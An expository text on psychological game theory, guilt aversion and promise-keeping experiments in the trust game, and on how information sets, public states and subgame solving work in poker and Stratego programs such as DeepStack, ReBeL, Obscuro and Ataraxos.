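The student's choice in the exam game also depended on his beliefs, but only because he didn't know which ending it would lead to. Bob moves last and knows what each choice will earn him. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020) point out in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* that in an ordinary game, the best choice of a player in this position does not depend on beliefs.

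The formula gives the same weight to reasonable and unreasonable expectations. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's survey gives the example of a taxi driver who expects the passenger to hand over everything in her wallet. The formula implies that a passenger sensitive enough to guilt would hand it all over, though in practice she might enjoy giving him nothing.

### Psychological games

John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced games of this kind in 1989 and called them psychological games. In their version, a player's payoff at each ending also depends on her belief hierarchy at the start of the game.

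*Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) adapts an earlier example in which only one player moves. Bob can act boldly or timidly while Ann watches. If Ann believes he will act boldly with probability *a*, he gets 2 − *a* from acting boldly and 3(1 − *a*) from acting timidly. When she is sure of what he will do, he prefers to do it, getting 1 rather than 0 if she expects boldness and 3 rather than 2 if she expects timidity. At *a* = 1/2 he is indifferent. The game therefore has three separate equilibria, which cannot happen in an ordinary game where only one player moves.

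The 1989 version isn't enough for the trust game, because Bob learns something about Ann's expectations when she goes in. Suppose *g* is 1 and Bob's estimate of *a* before the game is 0.2, so he plans not to roll. When Ann goes in, she gives up a certain $5 for an average of $10*a*, which makes sense only if *a* is at least 0.5. If Bob still thinks she is rational, he has to raise his estimate to at least 0.5. Not rolling is then worth at most 9 to him, so he rolls.

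This is forward induction again, except that Bob now infers what Ann believes instead of what she plans. The argument works whenever *g* is above 0.8. If Ann can follow it and knows that *g* is that high, she goes in with confidence. Battigalli and Dufwenberg admit that such knowledge of *g* may be unrealistic outside a family or a group of friends.

In the 1989 version, the only beliefs that affect payoffs are those players hold before the game, so Bob's guilt would still reflect his old estimate of 0.2. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's dynamic version uses the conditional beliefs from the outside-option game, so a player's payoff can depend on what any player believes at any point, and on other players' plans. Plans matter because they affect what a person expects to get. If Ann had intended to destroy her winnings, she would have expected nothing, and Bob could not let her down by keeping the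 money.

Equilibrium analysis gives a less definite answer, because the trust game has three sequential equilibria when *g* is 1. In the first, Ann goes in and is sure that Bob will roll. In the other two she stays out, either because she is sure he won't roll or because she thinks he will roll with probability 0.4, which makes him indifferent between rolling and not rolling. Sequential equilibrium allows these two because it assumes that players never change their minds about each other's beliefs, even after a surprising move. Bob would still think that Ann expected little from him after she had given up $5 to trust him. Forward induction leaves only the first equilibrium.

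### The experiment

Charness and Dufwenberg ran 15 sessions at the University of California, Santa Barbara, with 24 to 36 people in each. Everyone played once, in either Ann's role or Bob's. In some sessions the second movers could write a message to their partners before play, and in others the first movers could. Two of the five treatments raised the payoff from staying out to $7 for each player. Second movers chose without knowing whether their partners had gone in, but they knew their choice would count only if their partners had.

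After everyone had chosen, first movers guessed what percentage of second movers had rolled. Second movers guessed the average guess of the first movers who had gone in, which is a measure of *b*. A guess within five points of the truth earned $5.

| Treatment | First movers who went in | Second movers who rolled | Average guess of those who rolled | Average guess of those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
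| $5 for staying out, no messages | 56% | 44% | 54 | 40 |
| $5, second movers write | 74% | 67% | 73 | 45 |
| $5, first movers write | 67% | 39% | 70 | 50 |
| $7, no messages | 23% | 25% | 69 | 42 |
| $7, second movers write | 47% | 49% | 67 | 37 |

In every treatment, second movers who rolled thought that their partners had expected more of them, as guilt aversion predicts. Messages from second movers also raised trust and rolling, while messages from first movers made no significant difference.

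Charness and Dufwenberg then sorted the second movers' messages by whether they contained a promise to roll. Of the 48 people who promised, 79 per cent rolled, compared with 33 per cent of the 43 who made no promise. One person who wrote "Choose In and I will Roll You have my word" did not roll and kept the $14.

Reciprocity, the wish to be kind to people who are kind, would predict the opposite effect. If Ann believes Bob's promise, she expects to gain by trusting him, so her trust is less generous and he has less reason to be kind in return.

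The figures on beliefs are weaker evidence for guilt. Second movers who had promised guessed 63 on average, against 55 for those who had not. This 8-point gap in beliefs seems too small to explain a 46-point gap in behaviour, though people who were going to roll anyway may also have been more willing to promise. The choices may also have shaped the guesses, since someone who rolls may assume that most people would and that first movers know it. Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledge that their design cannot rule this out.

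*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* tests another explanation, that people kept their promises because the experimenters might find out if they didn't. It repeats the experiment with a double-blind procedure, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

### Guilt or keeping one's word?

People may dislike breaking promises, whatever the other person expects. Charness and Dufwenberg argued against this explanation partly because beliefs and rolling were correlated even when nobody could send a message. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, replied that generosity could explain that correlation. He added that a promise changes both what Bob has said and what Ann expects, so the original experiment could not separate their effects.

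Vanberg's own experiment, with 192 students in Jena, separated them by switching partners. Pairs exchanged messages, and then a random draw made one member of each pair the dictator, who chose whether to roll for the same amounts in euros, and the other the recipient, who had no choice. Before the dictators chose, half of them got a new recipient from another pair and could read that person's earlier conversation. Recipients never learned whether a switch had happened, so a promise raised their expectations equally in both cases. The table covers dictators who had promised to roll.

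| Dictator's recipient | Dictator's average estimate of the recipient's belief in a roll | Share who rolled |
|---|---|---|
| The person they had promised | 0.80 | 73% |
| Someone who had a promise from another person | 0.76 | 54% |
| Someone who had no promise | 0.62 | 52% |

Dictators thought the recipients in the first two rows expected about the same, but were much more likely to roll for a recipient they had made a promise to. Recipients' expectations differ between the second and third rows, but dictators' behaviour hardly does. Vanberg concludes that people value keeping their word for its own sake. He adds that they may still be avoiding guilt, but guilt from breaking an obligation rather than from disappointing someone.

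Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, varied recipients' expectations while holding the promise fixed. After a dictator had sent a message and the recipient had agreed to play, chance selected a device that determined whether the dictator could give anything. The probability that she could was 5/6 with the reliable device and 1/6 with the unreliable one. Both players learned which device had been selected, but only the dictator learned whether she could give. A dictator who could keep her promise might therefore face a recipient who expected a lot or one who expected very little. Dictators gave more when the device was reliable, and the effect came mainly from those who had made a promise.

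Ederer and Stremitzer's explanation is that people feel guilty about disappointing expectations only if their own promise supports those expectations. This explanation also fits Vanberg's result, since his switched dictators faced expectations that someone else had created. Ederer and Stremitzer estimate that slightly under half of their subjects had no aversion to guilt.

Recipients seem to know that people care more about their own promises than about other people's. In *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018) repeated Vanberg's design in Rome, but told players that the chance of a switch was either 25 or 75 per cent. Recipients who had received a promise put the chance of a roll at 0.74 on average when the chance of a switch was 25 per cent, and at 0.55 when it was 75 per cent. Without a promise, the averages were 0.42 and 0.41.

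Promises also affect behaviour outside the laboratory. *Promises on the go* reports a German field experiment in which 63 per cent of students who had promised to return at least half of a €4 payment did so, while 22 per cent returned money in a group that made no promise. This difference fits both explanations.

### Could ordinary payoffs do the same work?

An ordinary payoff can include anything a player cares about, so it can account for Bob's guilt at keeping the money if people only care about keeping their word. The modeller can add Bob's message to the tree, which makes "promised and then didn't roll" a separate ending, and lower his payoff there by a fixed amount. If Vanberg's explanation were complete, we would not need psychological games to explain promises.

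An ordinary game allows only one payoff for Bob at each ending, so it cannot represent guilt about expectations. When *g* is 1, his payoff from not rolling has to be 6 if he thinks Ann expected him to roll with probability 0.8, and 12 if he thinks she expected it with probability 0.2, even though the ending is the same.

A more careful version of the objection uses Harsanyi's types. Suppose chance decides whether Ann is a type who assigns probability 0.8 to Bob rolling or a type who assigns it 0.2, and Bob's payoff depends on her type. The 0.2 type expects only $2 from going in, so she stays out. If Ann goes in, Bob can therefore tell that she is the 0.8 type, so not rolling is worth 6 to him and he is certain to roll. But then Ann's 0.8 was wrong, and the payoff of 6 depends on that mistaken belief. Unlike the firms' costs in Harsanyi's example, Ann's expectation is about Bob's strategy,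 which the analysis is supposed to work out.

The modeller could instead look for fixed payoffs that agree with the solution. If Ann is sure that Bob will roll, his payoff from not rolling is 4, so he rolls and she is right. If she is sure he won't, his payoff from not rolling is 14, so he keeps the money and she is right. Each payoff gives a consistent ordinary game. Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove that, when payoffs depend only on endings and beliefs, fixing the beliefs at their equilibrium values turns a psychological game into an ordinary one with the same equilibrium strategies. But the modeller has to know what the players believe before choosing between 4 and 14.

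### What players learn when the game is over

The other reply to the objection is that an ordinary tree leaves out some information. If Ann goes in and gets nothing, she can't tell whether Bob rolled a 1 or never rolled. The usual information sets don't show this, because nobody moves at an ending. In an ordinary game this doesn't affect what anyone should do. But Bob might feel worse about keeping the money if Ann would find out, a possibility that Charness and Dufwenberg mention but do not test.

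Battigalli and Dufwenberg's survey gives an example from Douglas Bernheim. People's favourite colours range from 0 (dull) to 2 (bright), and the fashionable taste is 1. A person loses the square of the distance between his favourite colour and the one he wears, plus the square of the distance between 1 and what others think his favourite is. Suppose everyone wears 1 and would assume that anyone in another colour has the most extreme taste. Someone whose favourite is 1.5 loses 0.25 by wearing 1, and would lose 1 by wearing 1.5, so he conforms. If everyone's favourite colour becomes known afterwards, he loses 0.25 for his taste whatever he wears, so he is better off wearing 1.5. The two versions differ only in what people know at the end.

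In ordinary games, the predictions of sequential equilibrium and rationalizability depend only on what players know when they move, so changing what they learn afterwards cannot change the predictions. Battigalli and Dufwenberg cite an experiment by Steven Tadelis in which such a change did affect behaviour. Their framework therefore gives each player information sets at every node, including the end nodes. Battigalli and Generoso's information flows do the same by letting the rules specify messages to players who have no move to make.

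## Poker: what players know when it is not their turn

In the trust game, the ordinary tree did not show what Ann would learn once the game was over. Ordinary trees also leave out what players know while they wait for their turn. Battigalli and Bonanno show this with a small tree in which Ann picks A or B, Bob picks C or D without seeing her choice, and then Ann moves again, knowing everything that has happened.

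Bob has one information set, which contains the node after A and the node after B. When Ann moves again, play is at one of four nodes, AC, AD, BC or BD. Bob has no information set there because he doesn't move, so the tree doesn't specify whether he has found out what Ann picked. A completion of the tree is a description of what every player can tell apart at every node. This tree has several completions, and the table shows the two extremes for Bob.

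| Before Ann's second move | Groups of nodes that Bob cannot tell apart |
|---|---|
| Bob learns Ann's first choice | None, since he can tell all four nodes apart |
| Bob learns nothing | {AC, BC} and {AD, BD} |

In the second row, he remembers only his own choice. Both rows fit the tree equally well.

Each of the four nodes here starts a subgame, because Ann knows exactly where she is. Suppose play has reached AC. Both players know which subgame has begun if Bob has learned Ann's first choice. If he has learned nothing, he thinks play may be at BC instead. Theorists often assume that everyone knows when play has reached a subgame, but the information sets alone don't show whether Bob knows.

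This doesn't affect Bob's choices if he never moves again, but it can matter if the players can talk. Battigalli and Bonanno mention theories in which a group of players may agree partway through a game to change their plans. Such a theory might allow the change only if the group has common knowledge that it benefits all of them, and defining common knowledge at a node requires a partition for every player there.

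### How much a waiting player could know

Battigalli and Bonanno require a completion to meet four conditions:

- When it is a player's turn, she can tell apart exactly what her information set lets her tell apart.
- She remembers the choices she has made.
- She does not forget anything she knew earlier.
- She always knows how many moves there have been.

Among the completions that meet these conditions, one gives every player at least as much information as any other. Battigalli and Bonanno call it maximum information. It groups two nodes at the same stage for a player if play from both can still reach the same later information set of hers. She can't tell these nodes apart now, because she doesn't forget and would then still be able to tell them apart at that later set. Nodes linked by a chain of such pairs also go into one group, and she can tell nodes in different groups apart.

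With maximum information, whenever play reaches a subgame, that fact is common knowledge. When the game ends, the way it ended is common knowledge too. Players often know less than this. A poker player who folds does not usually see her opponent's cards, but with maximum information she would know them, because she has no later information set that this knowledge could contradict. The method also works only for trees in which players always know how many moves there have been, so it doesn't cover the candidate who could not tell whether the employer had phoned her first or second.

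### Public and private observations

Researchers who build poker programs ran into the same gap for practical reasons. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with Kuhn poker, a small game that Harold Kuhn analysed in 1950. Ann and Bob each put one chip in the pot and get one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. Ann can check or bet another chip. If she bets, Bob can call by matching the bet, or fold and lose his first chip. If she checks, Bob can check too or bet, and if he bets, Ann can call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

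There are six possible deals, so six nodes follow a check by Ann. Bob moves at these nodes, and his three information sets pair them by his card. The tree doesn't group the nodes for Ann, although she still knows her card.

Kovařík and colleagues propose a model called a factored-observation stochastic game. After every move, each player receives an observation, even if it is not her turn. Each observation has a private part and a public part. In Kuhn poker, a player's card is a private observation and a bet is a public one. A public state is the sequence of public observations so far, and the public states form a public tree. The ordinary tree for Kuhn poker has 24 nodes where someone has to act. The public tree has four such nodes: the start, after a check, after a bet, and after a check followed by a bet.

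Information is public when everyone receives it in a way that makes it obvious that everyone has, as when a dealer turns a card face up. Such information is always common knowledge, but players can also have common knowledge that was never made public. In Battigalli and Bonanno's tree, suppose the rules say that a referee always whispers Ann's first choice to Bob. Since everyone knows the rules, it is common knowledge that Bob knows her choice, even without a public announcement. Working out this kind of common knowledge can take a lot of reasoning about what others know, while a program can find the public information by reading the public observations.

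We can turn a factored-observation game into an ordinary game tree, then add information sets for every player at every node, as well as groups of nodes that share a public state. Kovařík and colleagues call the result an augmented tree. Unlike Battigalli and Generoso's information flows, it also marks which information is public.

If we remove the additions, we cannot always recover them. Kovařík and colleagues show two augmented trees with different public states that become the same ordinary tree. Similarly, in the game with A, B, C and D, if a referee announces both first moves aloud, there are four public states when Ann moves again. If the referee announces only Bob's move and shows Ann's to nobody, there are two.

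### A failed reconstruction

It might still be possible to find reasonable public states for a given tree, even if they aren't unique. In 2014, Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Michael Bowling defined a waiting player's information sets by what she knew at her own last move and the action she took there. Their definition is close to the completion in which Bob learns nothing.

In limit Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and the dealer then turns up shared cards over several rounds of betting with fixed bet sizes. Kovařík and colleagues applied the definition to one line of play in this game, in which both players made only the default bets. The definition gives five public states where we would expect 12, and the five don't match the rounds of the game.

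When the dealer turns up new cards, a player who acts second doesn't count as having seen them under the definition until her turn comes, because she had not seen them by her last move. Yet they are already face up on the table. Under maximum information, she would count as knowing them at once, because she will need to know them when she next acts, but hidden cards would also be revealed at the end of the hand.

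Poker researchers avoided this problem by writing programs that used the rules of poker directly. Kovařík and colleagues admit that this was confusing, since the programs relied on the intuitive public states while the formal analysis used different ones. Using the rules directly also made the methods hard to apply to other games.

### Why hidden cards make a game hard to split

In a game with perfect information, a program can study the current position without considering other parts of the game. Backward induction works this way, and chess programs do something similar when they look a few moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions they reach. In a game with hidden information, the value of a position can depend on how the players got there.

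*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double if either player chooses scissors. In equilibrium, each player chooses rock 40 per cent of the time, paper 40 per cent and scissors 20 per cent. Suppose player 1 is a program that moves first, in secret, and looks only one move ahead. Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, all three choices are worth zero on average, so the program cannot find the equilibrium proportions by comparing them.

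Kuhn poker shows the same dependence for a player who is about to act. The game has many equilibria, and the table compares Ann's strategy in two of them. A player's range is the probability distribution over her possible cards, given the public state and her strategy.

| Ann's strategy for her first move | Her range after a check (jack, queen, king) | Average value of a queen to Bob |
|---|---|---|
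| Always check | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 |
| Always bet a king, bet a jack a third of the time, never bet a queen | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 1 |

If Bob has the queen, Ann has the jack or the king. If she always checks, the jack and king are equally likely, and Bob breaks even by checking. If she uses the other strategy, she would have bet the king, so she has the jack and Bob is certain to win a chip. In both cases, the public state is the same and Bob's information set contains the same two nodes.

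A public belief state is a public state together with a range for each player. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses the same position in three-card poker to explain what a neural network needs to estimate values. The public history alone does not give the position a definite value. If the network also gets a player's private card, it evaluates a position that the opponent cannot respond to, because he doesn't know the card. The network therefore needs both players' ranges.

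### One step of splitting a game

Once we have a public belief state, we can treat the rest of the game as a separate game. Everyone knows the public state, so each player needs to consider only the deals that fit it, and knows that the others can do the same. Kovařík and colleagues' CFR-D method works as follows in Kuhn poker.

1. We divide the public tree into a trunk, which contains the opening moves, and the subgames below it. Here the trunk is Ann's first move, and the subgames start at the public states "check" and "bet".
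2. We choose a trial strategy for the trunk. Suppose Ann bets a king and checks everything else.
3. We calculate the ranges. After a bet, Ann is certain to have a king. After a check, she is equally likely to have a jack or a queen.
4. We solve each subgame as a game that begins by dealing cards according to the ranges. After a bet, Bob folds a jack or a queen, because he is certain that Ann has the king.
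5. We pass values back to the trunk, one for each card a player could have, including cards outside the range. If Ann had a jack and bet, Bob would fold a queen and call with a king, so she would average half a chip lost. If she checks a jack, she loses a whole chip.

Given these values, Ann should sometimes bluff with a jack, so the next trial strategy gives bluffing some probability. Bob then has a reason to call with a queen, so his reply changes too. The method adjusts each probability according to how much better or worse that action would have done in the rounds so far, and the average of the trial strategies approaches an equilibrium. A computer can solve the subgames one at a time without storing them all, which takes less memory than working on the whole game but is slower.

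The last step has to include values for cards outside the range. Otherwise, the method could never show that a jack is worth betting, since Ann never bets one in the first trial.

### Strategies as common knowledge

To calculate Ann's range after a check, we have to know how often she checks each card. Kovařík and colleagues say that for CFR-D it is enough to assume that the strategies used in the trunk are public knowledge. Brown and colleagues make a broader assumption, that the rules and all players' strategies are common knowledge. Information sets omit this kind of belief, which is also very strong here. Aumann and Brandenburger's two-player result did not need common knowledge of conjectures.

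Brown and colleagues explain the assumption with a card game in which each player gets one card from a deck of 52 and can fold, call or raise. In a second version, only a referee sees the cards. Each player, on their turn, announces how likely they would be to take each action with each possible card. The referee then draws an action using the probabilities announced for the card that player holds. Both players hear the announcements, so they can update the probabilities for both cards in the same way.

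The second version has no private information, because the players don't know their own cards. A position consists of the public observations and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. Brown and colleagues point out that the two versions are strategically identical if the players' strategies are common knowledge, since announcing the probabilities then tells nobody anything new. Methods for games like chess can therefore be adapted to poker, with public belief states in place of positions.

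When a program trains by playing both sides, it can calculate these probabilities exactly because it knows both strategies. The assumption is also reasonable for a team that has agreed on a strategy in advance. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues, 2021) describes a team as if it had a coordinator who sees only the public information and tells each player what to do with each possible private hand. Every player can run an identical copy of this coordinator, so the team doesn't need a real one. In tests on six tiny versions of the card game Hanabi, a learning method that used this idea solved all six, while five methods in which the players learned separately each solved between one and four.

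Brown and colleagues note that a poker program doesn't know the true probabilities of a human opponent's cards, because the opponent never announces his strategy. In a footnote, they offer one argument for assuming that players know each other's strategies, which is that someone who plays against you repeatedly would eventually work out yours. That explains why a program should expect others to learn its strategy, but gives it little reason to think it knows theirs.

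### Two poker programs

DeepStack (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a program that played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, avoided part of this problem. The game has more than 10^160 decision points. Earlier programs had solved a much smaller version of it in advance and translated each real situation into that version. Moravčík and colleagues tested four of these programs and found that each could be made to lose more than four times as much as a player who folds every hand.

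DeepStack instead calculated a new strategy each time it had to act. It kept track of its own range and an upper limit on what the opponent could expect to earn with each possible hand, and the new strategy had to respect those limits. DeepStack could therefore act without estimating how likely the opponent was to have each hand, and it didn't need the opponent's latest bet to update its records. It looked only a few actions ahead, and a neural network estimated the values beyond that point from the pot size, the public cards and both players' ranges. Those ranges came from the strategies DeepStack tried during the calculation, not from the opponent's actual play. In 44,000 hands against professional players, it won by a statistically significant margin.

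The network learned from millions of randomly generated poker situations. Brown and colleagues compare this with learning Go by placing stones on the board at random, since most situations generated this way would never occur in play. Their program, ReBeL, instead learned from the public belief states that came up when it played itself. They proved that the method converges to an equilibrium in any two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss. ReBeL beat a top professional at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, with far less built-in knowledge of poker than earlier programs.

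### When there is too much hidden information

Solving a subgame from a public state involves every private hand that fits it, and poker has unusually few.

| Game | Amount of hidden information |
|---|---|
| Two-player Texas hold'em | 1,326 possible private hands, and about 1.6 million deals that fit a public state |
| Fog of War chess | Up to 10^9 positions in one information set, and up to 10^18 that common knowledge does not rule out |
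| Stratego | More than 10^33 arrangements of the pieces |

In *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023) describe an extreme case in which the only public information is how much time has passed. A program that starts from the public state has to consider every decision that could arise at that time. In a game with no public information, it would have to solve the whole game again at each move.

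Because of this difficulty, one program for Stratego, a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces in secret, does not search ahead. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the program, DeepNash, which learned by playing itself. It reached the level of human experts but didn't surpass the best.

More recent programs search without starting from the full public state. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) calls this knowledge-limited subgame solving, because it considers only some of the positions that share a public state. A leading example is Obscuro, which Zhang and Sandholm (2025) present in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*. Obscuro plays Fog of War chess, in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those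 pieces could move to.

Zhang and Sandholm show two positions from this game, both after each side has moved twice, that look unrelated. A chain of at least nine "I think that you think" steps connects them, so a method based on common knowledge would have to include both. The chain is one of Aumann's walks between cells. To trace it, Zhang and Sandholm need information sets for players who are not moving, and they remark that theorists usually don't draw or even define these.

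Obscuro follows the chain for only three steps. If it knows that the opponent knows that it knows that play is not at some position, it ignores that position. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that this is not always sound in theory, because an ignored position may still be relevant. It would have been a serious mistake in the electronic mail game, where the players hold because the day might be ordinary, even when that possibility is many steps away. Such distant possibilities seem to matter much less in Fog of War chess. Obscuro beat the top-ranked human player by 16 games to 4 and scored 85 per cent against the best earlier program.

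Ataraxos, the program in Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, searches only at the decision it faces. It first learns a strategy by playing itself, and a second neural network learns from those games to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. When Ataraxos has to move, it draws several guesses from this network, plays out each candidate move under each guess, and makes one small adjustment to its original strategy in favour of the moves that did best.

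Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, losing 1 and drawing 4. Training cost a few thousand dollars. Similar programs beat three world champions at a smaller version of Stratego and set records in Hanabi.

Ataraxos's guesses about hidden pieces still depend on an assumption about strategies, because its network learned what an opponent's pieces are likely to be if he plays as Ataraxos does. Niemeijer played differently and, unlike Ataraxos, could adapt during the match. The result suggests that in such a complicated game, a program can do very well with a partly wrong belief about its opponent, perhaps because it changes its strategy only slightly at each move.

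Explicit beliefs may not always be necessary for strong play. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network to play a real-time strategy game with hidden information by having it play itself, with only wins and losses as feedback. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two best human players 189–67 and 32–18. *Modeling Uncertainty* (2025) instead proposes that the game model itself supply each player with a probability distribution over the possible positions, so that programs for many different games don't each have to work one out.

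### Opponents who do not follow the assumed strategy

Even a correct belief about the opponent can lead a program to a bad strategy. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows this with a version of matching pennies. Bob secretly picks heads or tails, and then Ann picks. She wins 1 from him if both pick heads, 2 if both pick tails, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, both pick heads two thirds of the time, and Ann wins 2/3 on average.

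If a program playing as Ann recalculates its move assuming Bob follows the equilibrium, heads wins 1 with probability 2/3 and tails wins 2 with probability 1/3, so every strategy looks equally good, including always picking heads. But if it always picks heads, Bob can switch to tails and lose nothing. The student in the exam game was indifferent in the same way.

The usual safeguard is to solve a slightly larger game. Before the program's decision, Bob gets an imaginary choice at each of his nodes: he can continue, or he can stop and take the payoff he could have expected there against the program's original strategy. If the program now always picks heads, Bob continues at the tails node and does better than before. The program therefore has to find a strategy against which he gains nothing by continuing. In theory, the new strategy is never easier to exploit than the original. DeepStack's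 limits on what each opposing hand could earn serve a similar purpose.

Safety does not guarantee improvement. If the program's original strategy was to pick heads half the time, it guarantees only 1/2. This is still its best strategy in the larger game, because moving towards picking heads two thirds of the time, as in the equilibrium, would let the imaginary Bob gain at the tails node.

Kubicek and colleagues replace the explicit larger game with extra training during play, so their method can handle games too big to write out. With this training, the program won more than 80 per cent of its Battleship games against an opponent without it. In large games, the unsafe version, which assumes that both players have followed a fixed strategy so far, often did better than the safe one. Kubicek and colleagues also prove that penalising a program for moving away from its original strategy limits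 the damage even without the safeguard, which may help explain why Ataraxos can rely on imperfect beliefs.

All these methods aim to avoid losing to a strong opponent. Against a weak one, a program could win more by learning how he plays. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes a search method that uses a model of a particular opponent's strategy to look for ways to profit from his mistakes. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how far the program adapts to him and how exploitable it becomes as a result.

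*AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents a poker program that learns about its opponent from the hands they have already played, so it doesn't need a model of that opponent in advance. In Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, another small poker game, it won substantially more against players with deliberate flaws and stayed competitive against equilibrium strategies. Two opponents who make the same bets in the current hand may require different replies because one has bluffed too often in earlier hands, but the information set for the current hand is the same for both.
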